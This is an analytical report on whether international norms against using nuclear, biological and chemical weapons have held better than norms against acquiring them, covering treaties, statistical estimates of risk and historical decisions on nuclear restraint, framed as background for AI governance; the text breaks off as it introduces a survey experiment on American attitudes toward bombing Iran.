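# Norms against using and against acquiring nuclear and biological weapons, and what they imply for governing AI

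## What do the rules forbid, and how often have they been broken?

Governments usually group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Some international rules forbid states to use them, and others forbid states to have them. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. But nine states now have nuclear weapons, and several governments ran secret biological weapons programmes after agreeing to ban such weapons. At first sight, states follow rules against using these weapons more reliably than rules against acquiring them.

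People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to look to this history. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, drew lessons for AI from the limited spread of the bomb in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Lena Trabucco drew similar lessons from chemical weapons law in a commentary for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. Such lessons must be true of the weapons themselves before they can be applied to AI, and whether they are depends a good deal on what one counts.

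### Norms, taboos and the acts they cover

A norm is a shared expectation about what states ought to do, whether or not it is law. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons, which they saw as simply the latest military technology. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald observes in *The Nuclear Taboo* that no one in those countries thinks this way now, and the change shows the effect of a norm against acquiring these weapons.

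A taboo is a norm so strong that people regard breaking it as wrong in itself, whatever the gain. A tradition of non-use produces the same restraint out of prudence and concern for reputation, without the moral force. In Tannenwald's example, the 1991 Gulf War, a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would not have killed many civilians, and Iraq could not have replied in kind. A president who rejects that option because it is simply not done is obeying a taboo, while one who rejects it because using nuclear weapons first would ruin the country's standing and tempt others to follow is keeping up a tradition. Because the two cases look the same from outside, Tannenwald locates the taboo in the belief about the behaviour, not in the behaviour itself.

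In this report, "use" means detonating or releasing a weapon against people, animals, crops or property. This includes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not threats or the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since then, although some of those tests harmed people. Tannenwald also excludes tests, and notes that states have relied on nuclear weapons in other ways throughout this time, including for deterrence. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response so harmful that attacking would not be worthwhile.

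Acquisition means developing, producing, buying or otherwise obtaining a weapon, as Pakistan did when it built nuclear weapons. A programme is an organised state effort to obtain one, whether or not it succeeds. Iraq never had a nuclear bomb, but it had a covert programme that UN inspectors dismantled after the 1991 war. Latency is the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. The usual example is Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry but no nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk, two dozen countries have some degree of latency.

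### What the treaties forbid, and to whom

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans only the use of gas and bacteriological weapons. It grew out of a United States proposal, made at a conference on the arms trade, to ban the export of gas for war. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington), France suggested prohibiting the use of poison gas in war, and Poland proposed adding bacteriological methods. The preamble, in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), describes gas warfare as already "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", so the negotiators at least claimed to be writing down a norm that existed before the law.

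Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counts 146 parties as of April 2025 and notes that the Protocol, as part of the laws of war, did not itself restrict acquisition or stockpiling. It applies only among its parties and has no provision for verification, meaning checks by inspection, measurement or data on whether parties comply. Many governments joined with reservations that kept their right to retaliate in kind, so for them the Protocol came close to a promise not to use the banned weapons first.

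The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, regulates who may have nuclear weapons, but none of its articles forbids their use. The treaty text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help any other state get them. Article II commits all other parties not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article VI requires every party, including the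 five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but that conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Article X lets a party leave if it gives three months' notice and states the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, which chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports. Euronews published *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) a day later. Iran was still a party at that point, and its official position was that it did not seek the bomb.

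India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it when they built nuclear weapons, though they did go against what most other states expected of them. Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today, only North Korea built them after promising under the NPT not to.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, applies the same rules to every party. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties and four further signatories. All parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article I does not list use among the acts it forbids, but the preamble, in NTI's copy of the text, calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". UNODA describes use as "effectively" prohibited, since a state would have to possess the weapons to use them. The Geneva Protocol still provides the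 explicit ban on use. The BWC provides no inspectors, but a party that suspects another of cheating can consult, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 29 April 1997, closes these gaps for chemical arms. According to NTI, it bans developing, stockpiling and using them, and requires parties to destroy any they have. It also created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose verification powers Trabucco describes as intrusive. The convention has 193 parties. The only states outside it, according to the Arms Control Association, are Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have done neither.

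No general treaty banned the use of nuclear weapons until 2017. Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (text hosted by the International Committee of the Red Cross) forbids parties ever to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory. According to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, 75 states have ratified the treaty and 26 more have only signed it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference.

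So the norm against nuclear use, which looks the firmest, has the weakest legal basis among the states that could break it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has accepted a general treaty ban on nuclear use. The five that the NPT recognises have accepted narrower bans, in protocols to regional agreements such as the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which protects Latin America and the Caribbean. A tally of treaty violations would therefore show almost none for nuclear use, because so few treaty rules restrict it. A fair test has to count acts and record separately which of them broke a promise.

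### How many programmes, arsenals and uses

Chemical weapons have the best records, because the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) required states to declare their stocks on joining. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy and research group in Washington, lists eight that did: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Their declared stocks totaled about 72,300 metric tons when the convention entered into force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical weapons and security threats* dates the end of their destruction to 2023. Nuclear arsenals are fairly well known, although Israel has never confirmed its own. No treaty body verifies totals for biological weapons, and the figures for them are minimums drawn from the best-documented cases.

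| Weapon | Known programmes | States that obtained weapons | States that hold them now | Confirmed state uses since the end of the Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | At least 14: the ten builders in the next column, plus Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, all named by Asterisk. Uncertain: Iran denies seeking weapons, and states that only explored the option would raise the total. | 10 built them: today's nine and South Africa, by Asterisk's account. 13 if one adds Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads. | 9, as listed by WPXI. Firm. | None, on Tannenwald's definition, which excludes tests. Firm. |
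| Biological | No agreed total. At least 4 (Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq), from official admissions and inquiries. | At least the same 4. Very uncertain: a programme can stop short of a usable weapon, or hide one. | Unknown. No state admits to any. | Few or none, depending on the proof demanded. An attack can pass for a natural outbreak. |
| Chemical | At least the 8 that declared stocks under the CWC. Too low, since it omits most armies of the First World War. | At least the same 8, from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. | No declared stocks since 2023, according to SIPRI. Uncertain for Syria and for the four states outside the CWC. | At least 2 user states: Syria, named by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Iraq in the 1980s. Counts of single attacks vary widely. |

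The chemical row shows that norms against use do not always hold better than norms against acquisition. Two of the eight declared possessors, Iraq and Syria, used chemical weapons after 1945. Syria kept using them after it joined the CWC in 2013 and also failed to declare everything it had, so it broke the rules on both use and possession. If norms against use do hold better, that is true of nuclear weapons and perhaps of biological ones.

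### What eighty years without nuclear use can show

Zero is a small number to do statistics with, but it does carry some information. Let p be the chance that some state uses a nuclear weapon in a given year. If every year carries the same risk, and what happens in one year has no bearing on the next, the chance of 80 clean years in a row is (1 − p)^80. One can then ask how large p would have to be before such a run became a one-in-twenty fluke:

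(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

Statisticians use a shortcut here called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In this case the limit is about 3/80, so the record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3.7%, or one year in 27.

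This is a ceiling, not an estimate. A yearly risk of 1% would produce 80 years without nuclear use 45% of the time, and a yearly risk of 0.1% would do so 92% of the time, so the record does little to distinguish between those two rates. The chance of nuclear use in the coming decade is about 31% at the ceiling, but about 1% if the yearly risk is 0.1%. Eighty years of non-use therefore do not, alone, prove that the norm is secure.

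The two assumptions are also false, so 3.7% could be too high or too low. Tannenwald reports that nuclear threats were more frequent in the 1940s and 1950s and that senior American officials actively considered using the weapons several times in the 1950s, but she finds little evidence of such deliberation after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If the early years were more dangerous, the risk in later years was below 3.7%. But past years limit the risk only for similar years, and a year with a new kind of crisis or a tenth nuclear power could be more dangerous.

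Acquisition looks worse than use on the same yearly scale. Nine states built nuclear weapons after the United States did (South Africa later gave up its six weapons), or about one every nine years, a rate of 11% a year. That is three times the highest rate of nuclear use consistent with the record, so the claim holds so far.

The evidence that one norm has held better than the other weakens if we count only broken promises. In the 56 years since the NPT came into force, one state, North Korea, has obtained nuclear weapons after undertaking not to, a rate of 1.8% a year. No state used nuclear weapons in that period, but the yearly rate of use could still be as high as 5.2%. These figures therefore don't show which norm has held better.

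### Choosing what to divide by

Violations can also be counted by state rather than by year. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states, 186 parties to the NPT have promised not to acquire the bomb. Asterisk's essay mentions six that ran illicit programmes or secretly extracted plutonium: Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran, North Korea and Romania. That is about 3%, a good record for a rule of international security. It also compares well with expectations at the time. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might obtain a military nuclear capability by the 1970s.

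Most of the 186 could not have built a bomb anyway, so their abstaining is not evidence of restraint. Adding Asterisk's two dozen latent states to the nine that have the weapons gives about 33 states that can or could fairly readily build them. Ten of these did, which raises the failure rate from 3% to 30%. The higher rate somewhat overstates the norm's weakness, because several of the ten armed before there was much of a norm, and because export controls are part of the reason so many states remain incapable. Still, the norm is tested in the capable states, so 30% seems a better measure than 3% of how well it holds under temptation.

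Only states with nuclear weapons can use them, so the relevant group for nuclear use is ten states, none of which has used them since 1945. With ten in place of 80, the formula above gives an upper limit of 26%, so the record does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that a quarter of all nuclear-armed states would eventually use their weapons. The gap between 30% and zero accurately describes what happened, but because the sample is so small, it is much weaker evidence of a lasting difference between the norms.

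Today's nine nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for about 520 state-years in total, counting from each state's first test, or from 1967 for Israel. Three divided by 520 gives a ceiling of roughly 0.6% per state per year. With nine such states, the ceiling on present risk for the world as a whole is about 5% a year. This is higher than 3.7% because there were fewer than nine nuclear-armed states for most of the period.

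The argument for counting crises rather than years is that a quiet year barely tests the norm against use, just as a state without reactors barely tests the norm against acquisition. Tannenwald's introduction mentions ten wars and confrontations in which a nuclear-armed state might have been tempted to use its weapons but held back: Korea, the Quemoy and Matsu crisis of 1954, Cuba, Vietnam, the 1973 Middle East war, the Falklands, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, the Gulf War, and the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Ten trials again give a ceiling of 26%, this time per crisis. She chose these cases to argue about deterrence and did not mean them as a full list; a list of 50 crises would lower the ceiling to 6%. Crises are the most relevant denominator but also the easiest to manipulate, because the count depends on what qualifies as a crisis. Acquisition has no matching count, because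 a government can reconsider whether to seek the bomb in any year without telling anyone.

The usual comparison is also unfair. Critics of the acquisition norm count failed programmes, such as Iraq's and Libya's, as breaches, but nobody counts a plan to use nuclear weapons that a president rejected, or a threat that worked, as a breach of the norm against use. Attempts to acquire weapons should be compared with attempts to use them. The American deliberations of the 1950s would then count against the norm on nuclear use, giving it a patchy record for its first fifteen years.

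### What secrecy hides

All of these rates rest on known cases. A nuclear explosion over a city is public within minutes, but governments try to conceal weapons programmes, and sometimes they are never discovered. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state itself declares the materials and sites that the IAEA may inspect. The agency learned only in the 1990s of Iraq's covert programme and of the plutonium extracted in Romania and North Korea. It then drew up a stricter arrangement, the Additional Protocol. According to Asterisk, the protocol is in force in 140 states, all of which accepted it voluntarily.

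The known cases clearly undercount the violations, but nobody knows by how much. If outsiders eventually discover three-quarters of programmes, the six known cheats imply eight in total. If they discover half, the total is twelve, and the share of NPT parties that violated the treaty rises from 3% to above 6%. Outsiders can also suspect programmes that don't exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that its own inspectors later found had ended years before. On balance, these errors probably make the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons look more effective than it is and leave the record of non-use unchanged.

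The counts for biological weapons are even less reliable. They miss acquisitions when a programme stays hidden, and they miss uses when doctors mistake a release for a natural outbreak. No inspectorate exists to reduce either error. The apparent success of the norm against biological use could therefore be due partly to restraint and partly to failures of detection, and the counts cannot show how much each contributes.

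## Why have nuclear weapons not been used since 1945?

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but the reason is disputed. If leaders held back only because they feared retaliation, or because other weapons were more effective, then the norm against using them explains little of this record.

### Five explanations

The usual answer is deterrence, meaning that leaders don't use nuclear weapons because they expect nuclear retaliation. Tannenwald accepts this for the United States and the Soviet Union from about the late 1950s, when American territory became vulnerable to a Soviet reply. Deterrence can also apply to wars against states without nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) explains that such a state may have a nuclear-armed patron, and that a leader may fear that using the bomb once would make others more willing to use it later.

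Another explanation is that nuclear weapons were seldom useful, because there were too few bombs, there were no suitable targets, or conventional weapons could do the same job more easily. Luck may also have played a part. The best-known examples involve nuclear false alarms, but it could also be luck that an enemy gave way before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), the political scientist T. V. Paul argues that a tradition of non-use partly explains why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against non-nuclear states. He traces the tradition to the horrendous effects of a nuclear attack, which would damage the attacker's reputation so much that leaders deter themselves. He also thinks that states can abandon the tradition under pressure, and in 2010 he saw several widening the conditions under which they might use nuclear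 weapons.

Tannenwald attributes three effects to the nuclear taboo. The regulative effect is to stop leaders from using nuclear weapons first when they otherwise might. The constitutive effect is to shape the categories in which people think, so that they see nuclear weapons as "weapons of mass destruction" rather than large bombs, and see not using them as part of being a civilised state. The permissive effect is a by-product of the taboo. Because people direct their disapproval at nuclear weapons, they look less hard at conventional ones that do similar damage. Tannenwald claims that no explanation can account for the whole pattern of non-use without the taboo, but not that the taboo explains most of it.

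| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Restraint depends on the opponent's power to retaliate, directly or through a patron. States without nuclear weapons avoid attacking states that have them. |
| Low military usefulness | Leaders compare weapons by results alone. Their interest in nuclear use rises when bombs are plentiful and targets are good. |
| Tradition | Leaders plan for nuclear use and discuss it, then hold back because of the damage to their reputation. Restraint loosens when circumstances change. |
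| Taboo | Officials call nuclear use wrong whatever the result, and resist even studying it. They reject a nuclear weapon that does no more harm than a conventional one. |
| Luck | Leaders are ready to use the weapons, and an event outside their control makes it unnecessary. |

Paul objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have military strategies that call for using nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Tannenwald would reply that the taboo grew over time and that it can restrain people who don't share it. A leader who sees nothing wrong with nuclear weapons may still weigh other people's outrage against using them. Tannenwald calls this form of the taboo instrumental, and its observable effects are almost the same as those of Paul's tradition. Telling the two apart requires evidence of personal conviction, or of a refusal to consider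 using nuclear weapons at all.

The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons mattered much, because industrial countries had been growing less willing to fight major wars since the First World War. Tannenwald answers that many smaller wars still occurred. In several of them, a nuclear power fought an opponent that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. These wars are the best places to look for a norm against nuclear use, because ordinary deterrence should not have applied.

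### Korea

In August 1945, there was no norm against using nuclear weapons. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon of modern war. Most of the leaders who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it once it was ready, and the few officials with doubts had to justify their doubts.

In 1950 President Truman sent American troops to fight in Korea, where they at times came close to defeat by North Korean and then Chinese forces. Neither North Korea nor China had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which had first tested one in 1949, could do little to threaten the United States. Tannenwald's study of the American records shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless advised against using the bomb, largely on military grounds. They thought the stockpile was too small to use up in Asia when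 Europe mattered more, and they saw few good targets.

The generals disagreed about whether there were suitable targets, and their views on targets matched their views on use, so this evidence supports the usefulness explanation less strongly than it first appears to. General MacArthur and the weapons specialists, who favoured using the bomb, saw many targets. In March 1951, a research group from Johns Hopkins University told MacArthur that many large targets existed but that American forces were badly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald suggests that Truman's dislike of the weapon had slowed those preparations. If so, part of the military obstacle had an indirect moral cause, though the documents do not prove this.

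Truman also learned that using the bomb would damage his standing abroad. On 30 November 1950 he told reporters that its use was under active consideration and that commanders in the field would decide. The statement was untrue, according to *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010), but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But in April 1951 the US government authorised General Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, to respond with atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

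Under President Eisenhower, a shortage of bombs no longer explained why the United States did not use them. The American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953 and now included smaller weapons for the battlefield. The usefulness explanation predicts that interest in using them should have risen, and it did: the National Security Council discussed nuclear use seven times in the spring of 1953. But the minutes also record a non-military obstacle. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons, and Eisenhower agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu". On 31 March Dulles admitted that, with world opinion as it was, the United States could not use an atomic bomb.

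Eisenhower's and Dulles's remarks are some of the best evidence that a norm discouraged the use of nuclear weapons. The two men were speaking in secret to their own colleagues and wanted the norm gone, so they had no reason to invent it.

The taboo did not stop the Eisenhower administration from planning to use nuclear weapons. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean armistice talks failed. As General Collins outlined it, American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, making them better targets for the bomb. A few weeks later China accepted terms, for reasons of its own. Tannenwald concedes that this was partly luck, and credits the taboo with buying time by preventing a casual resort to the bomb. That seems fair, but the taboo did not rule out using the bomb,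 and nobody can know what Eisenhower would have done if the talks had collapsed.

### Vietnam

By the 1960s the United States had plenty of warheads, and Vietnam had plenty of suitable targets, such as ports, bridges, railways and airfields. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that nuclear strikes on such targets might have killed fewer people than the war did. The United States still lost the war without using nuclear weapons, and Bundy recalled that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply played very little part in this restraint. Neither low usefulness nor simple deterrence explains it well.

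Fear of escalation is harder to rule out as an explanation. American leaders worried that using nuclear weapons in North Vietnam would bring in China, and that beating China might require using them again. In February 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against the Chinese would put the Soviet Union under strong pressure to intervene. He added that the United States would be accused of using such weapons only against non-white people. Deterrence theorists can cite Ball's concern about Soviet intervention as evidence for their explanation, and Paul can cite his concern about the accusation.

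Some officials seem to have thought nuclear use simply wrong. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy relied on the threat to do so. At a conference in 1997 he denied that world opinion had been a factor and called nuclear use "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Tannenwald takes this as a sign of conviction. But the remark is partly about military usefulness, and McNamara made it thirty years later, when it reflected well on him. Documents from the time are better evidence. A list of military options drawn up in September 1967 included devastating part of North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons, and described the idea as "virtually unthinkable".

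The most telling episode is a 1965 briefing to State Department planners by Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who wanted nuclear weapons used. He described several hypothetical designs. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would have only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed them all. They can hardly have been objecting to the damage, since the effects on the target would have been those of an ordinary weapon. A taboo would explain their reaction, but so would a fear that any nuclear explosion, however harmless, would make the next one easier. The account is also Cohen's own recollection, and he was a disappointed advocate. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the view that officials were comparing weapons only by their results.

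In early 1968, while North Vietnamese forces were besieging American marines at Khe Sanh, General Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington soon closed it because they feared a leak. President Johnson kept asking his generals to assure him that conventional forces would be enough. The study fits Paul's view that leaders do consider nuclear use, but its quick end fits Tannenwald's view that even studying the subject had become dangerous.

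In 1969 President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that possibly included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis, but Nixon claimed to have considered it four times. Tannenwald concludes that Nixon probably did not share the taboo and that other people's abhorrence held him back.

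Duck Hook is weaker evidence for a nuclear norm than she suggests. The protesters were marching against the war, and most could not have known about a plan that Nixon had kept even from his secretaries of state and defense. He also cancelled the plan's conventional operations, such as bombing Hanoi and mining harbours, which ordinary opposition to a bigger war would explain. Nixon's own account of his thinking before he took office is better evidence. He said he rejected both using nuclear weapons and bombing dikes because of the uproar they would cause. But the dikes example shows that a conventional attack could also be too politically damaging.

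### The Gulf and the Falklands

When the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991, it had nearly a thousand nuclear weapons aboard its own and allied ships in the Persian Gulf. Military planners examined nuclear responses to an Iraqi chemical or biological attack, but the options never reached political leaders for a decision. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled telling the Secretary of Defense, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said of nuclear use that "we just don't do things like that", an attitude Eisenhower had tried to talk his advisers out of in 1953.

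The obvious objection is that the United States did not need nuclear weapons to beat Iraq. Tannenwald agrees, but replies that it had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma on nuclear weapons had led governments to develop them. This is plausible up to a point, but if every adequate conventional weapon counts as evidence for the taboo, the taboo becomes impossible to refute. President Bush's decision in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if Iraq used chemical ones, is better evidence, because he ruled out nuclear weapons in the case where using them would have been easiest to excuse. His government still hinted at a nuclear reply to frighten Saddam Hussein, which shows that American leaders found the threat useful even after deciding not to carry it out.

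The Gulf War also shows the permissive effect. The coalition dropped about 250,000 tons of conventional bombs in 43 days. It used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to small nuclear weapons, and it wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems. Many civilians later died from disease and from lack of food, clean water and medical care. Officials said they could do as much damage as nuclear weapons would, without the moral drawback. This is a problem for Paul's theory, which attributes the harm to a country's reputation from using nuclear weapons to their horrendous effects. If that were right, equal destruction by other means should have harmed the coalition's reputation about as much.

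The Falklands War of 1982 is less informative. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the islands from Britain, which did, and Britain fought back with only conventional forces. Fear of Argentine retaliation cannot explain this restraint, but many other things could. The Argentine troops were on British territory among British residents, which made them poor nuclear targets, and Britain won without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald cites the war as a puzzle for deterrence but does not examine what British ministers said, so we cannot tell from her work whether they thought nuclear use was wrong or merely pointless.

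Deterrence theory predicts that a non-nuclear state will hesitate to attack a nuclear one, yet Argentina attacked one, as China had done in Korea and as Iraq did when it fired on Israel and on American forces in 1991. Tannenwald suggests that such states may have counted on the norm to protect them. If so, the norm restrains nuclear powers and also makes them a little easier to attack. But the attackers may equally have judged that nuclear weapons would be no use against them.

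### Cost, credibility and competing norms

Goddard and Larkin think scholars have distinguished these explanations poorly. They mainly criticize recent research that uses survey experiments to contrast "rational" with "moral" reasons for non-use. They say this research merges two different reasons under "rational" and leaves out a process under "moral".

"Deterrence" combines two reasons for not using nuclear weapons, the severity of the expected retaliation and the credibility of the enemy's threat to retaliate. The two often go together, but not always. In the 1950s Eisenhower threatened massive nuclear retaliation for local attacks. The retaliation would have been catastrophic, but critics doubted that any president would start a general nuclear war over a minor one. Smaller, more accurate weapons make the threat easier to believe, which should discourage an enemy from using nuclear weapons,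 but they also make the consequences of nuclear use less severe. Deterrence therefore predicts either more or less nuclear use, depending on whether severity or credibility matters more.

The distinction also helps explain why the United States did not use atomic bombs in Korea. One of the Joint Chiefs' worries was that the bombs might fail to decide the war and then no longer frighten anyone. Protecting the credibility of American threats elsewhere was a selfish reason for restraint, and it would have applied even without a norm against nuclear use or an enemy able to retaliate.

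What the research omits, on Goddard and Larkin's account, is argument. Most studies treat a norm as a fixed rule that is either strong or weak. In practice people live under several norms at once and appeal to whichever supports the policy they want. Dulles's campaign to have nuclear weapons treated as conventional was a contest of this sort, and by the late 1950s he had lost it. (Tannenwald also describes the early taboo as contested, so the criticism applies more to the surveys than to her history.)

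Low-yield weapons could reopen the debate over using nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin cite Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used Minuteman III missiles, which carry 300-kiloton warheads. Accurate low-yield weapons might kill as few as 700 if they exploded in the air, which reduces fallout.

Suppose, for illustration, that a conventional campaign against the same silos would kill 5,000 civilians. The taboo and the duty to spare civilians both rule out using the larger warheads, but they conflict over the smaller ones. The taboo still forbids any nuclear weapon, while someone who cares only about the number of deaths would choose the nuclear strike and save 4,300 lives. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), Goddard describes this as direct competition between the taboo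 and harm reduction.

The calculation leaves out that fire and radiation are hard to predict, that even a small nuclear weapon would kill huge numbers of people in a city, and that China might retaliate. But the moral argument is serious, and campaigners against nuclear weapons may have accidentally strengthened it. They often condemn the weapons as indiscriminate, which invites the reply that a more accurate one would be acceptable.

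Two wars partly test which norm prevails. Bundy thought that nuclear weapons might have killed fewer people in Vietnam, and some reports during the Gulf crisis suggested that in certain circumstances they would mean fewer deaths on both sides. The United States did not use them in either war. This is mildly reassuring, although in neither case did a president compare two casualty estimates and choose the option with more deaths. Goddard and Larkin do not predict which side will win the argument next time. Their theory is compatible with either result, which makes it realistic but hard to test.

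### How much credit the norm deserves

The strongest evidence for the norm's influence is the change in what officials had to justify. In 1945 they needed a reason not to use the bomb, but by 1991 the few people who publicly proposed using it against Iraq were dismissed as cranks. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain this change, because neither Japan nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A lack of weapons cannot explain it either, since the United States had far more of them in 1991, including small ones suited to a desert battlefield.

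The norm also created the political obstacles that Eisenhower and Dulles complained about. Their government was the strongest in the world and resisted the norm for years, so the norm was not simply a rule the powerful made for their own convenience. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald traces it partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons. American public opinion had turned against first use by 1954, well before most policymakers did.

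The evidence is much less clear on whether leaders obeyed the norm out of conviction or out of fear of the reaction. The norm has some effect in either case, because there would be little reaction to fear if nobody thought nuclear use was wrong. But the motive affects how far one can rely on the norm. Tannenwald herself sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained if he could have used small nuclear weapons in secret.

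In some cases, we cannot tell how much, if at all, the norm contributed to restraint. Since the late 1950s, fear of retaliation alone could have kept nuclear-armed rivals from using the weapons against each other, so a taboo may have added a great deal or nothing. In Korea in 1953, the Chinese settled before Eisenhower had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in Vietnam, moral objections were mixed with fear of a wider war.

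The detailed evidence also comes from only one of the ten states that have built the bomb. Tannenwald acknowledges that a norm may restrain the United States more easily because it is an open democracy, and she suspects that Israel and Pakistan may respect the taboo mainly out of deference to others. Deterrence does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan by opponents who had no nuclear weapons. But we cannot tell from the outcome alone whether Soviet leaders thought using nuclear weapons was wrong, useless or too damaging to their reputation.

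## How firmly is nuclear non-use held today?

The best documents on nuclear restraint are decades old, and they record what a few officials thought. Since 2013 researchers have also tried to measure the norm directly with survey experiments. They describe a fictional war to people and ask whether they would use nuclear weapons in it, randomly assigning them to slightly different versions of the story. If the groups answer differently, the change in the story is the likely reason.

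### The American experiments

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, which the president could attack with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. About a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, rising to about half when the conventional strike was half as likely to work.

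Someone who obeys a taboo should refuse the nuclear strike however well it works. Press and colleagues conclude that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judge it mainly by its military results. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This concern is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to Tannenwald's taboo. Still, when both weapons worked equally well, only a fifth of people chose the nuclear strike. People who saw no difference between the weapons would have split about evenly, so most did have some aversion to nuclear use.

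In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino set out to recreate the choice President Truman faced in 1945, which ordinary polls about Hiroshima never do. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945, but only 46% thought them right in 2015. Sagan and Valentino suspected that people who condemned the bombings would make the same decision if they faced it again.

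In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a fictional news story about a war with Iran. In the story, Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, in which case about 20,000 Americans would die, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. Different groups read about different bombings. The figures below come from War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* and Sagan and Valentino's *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

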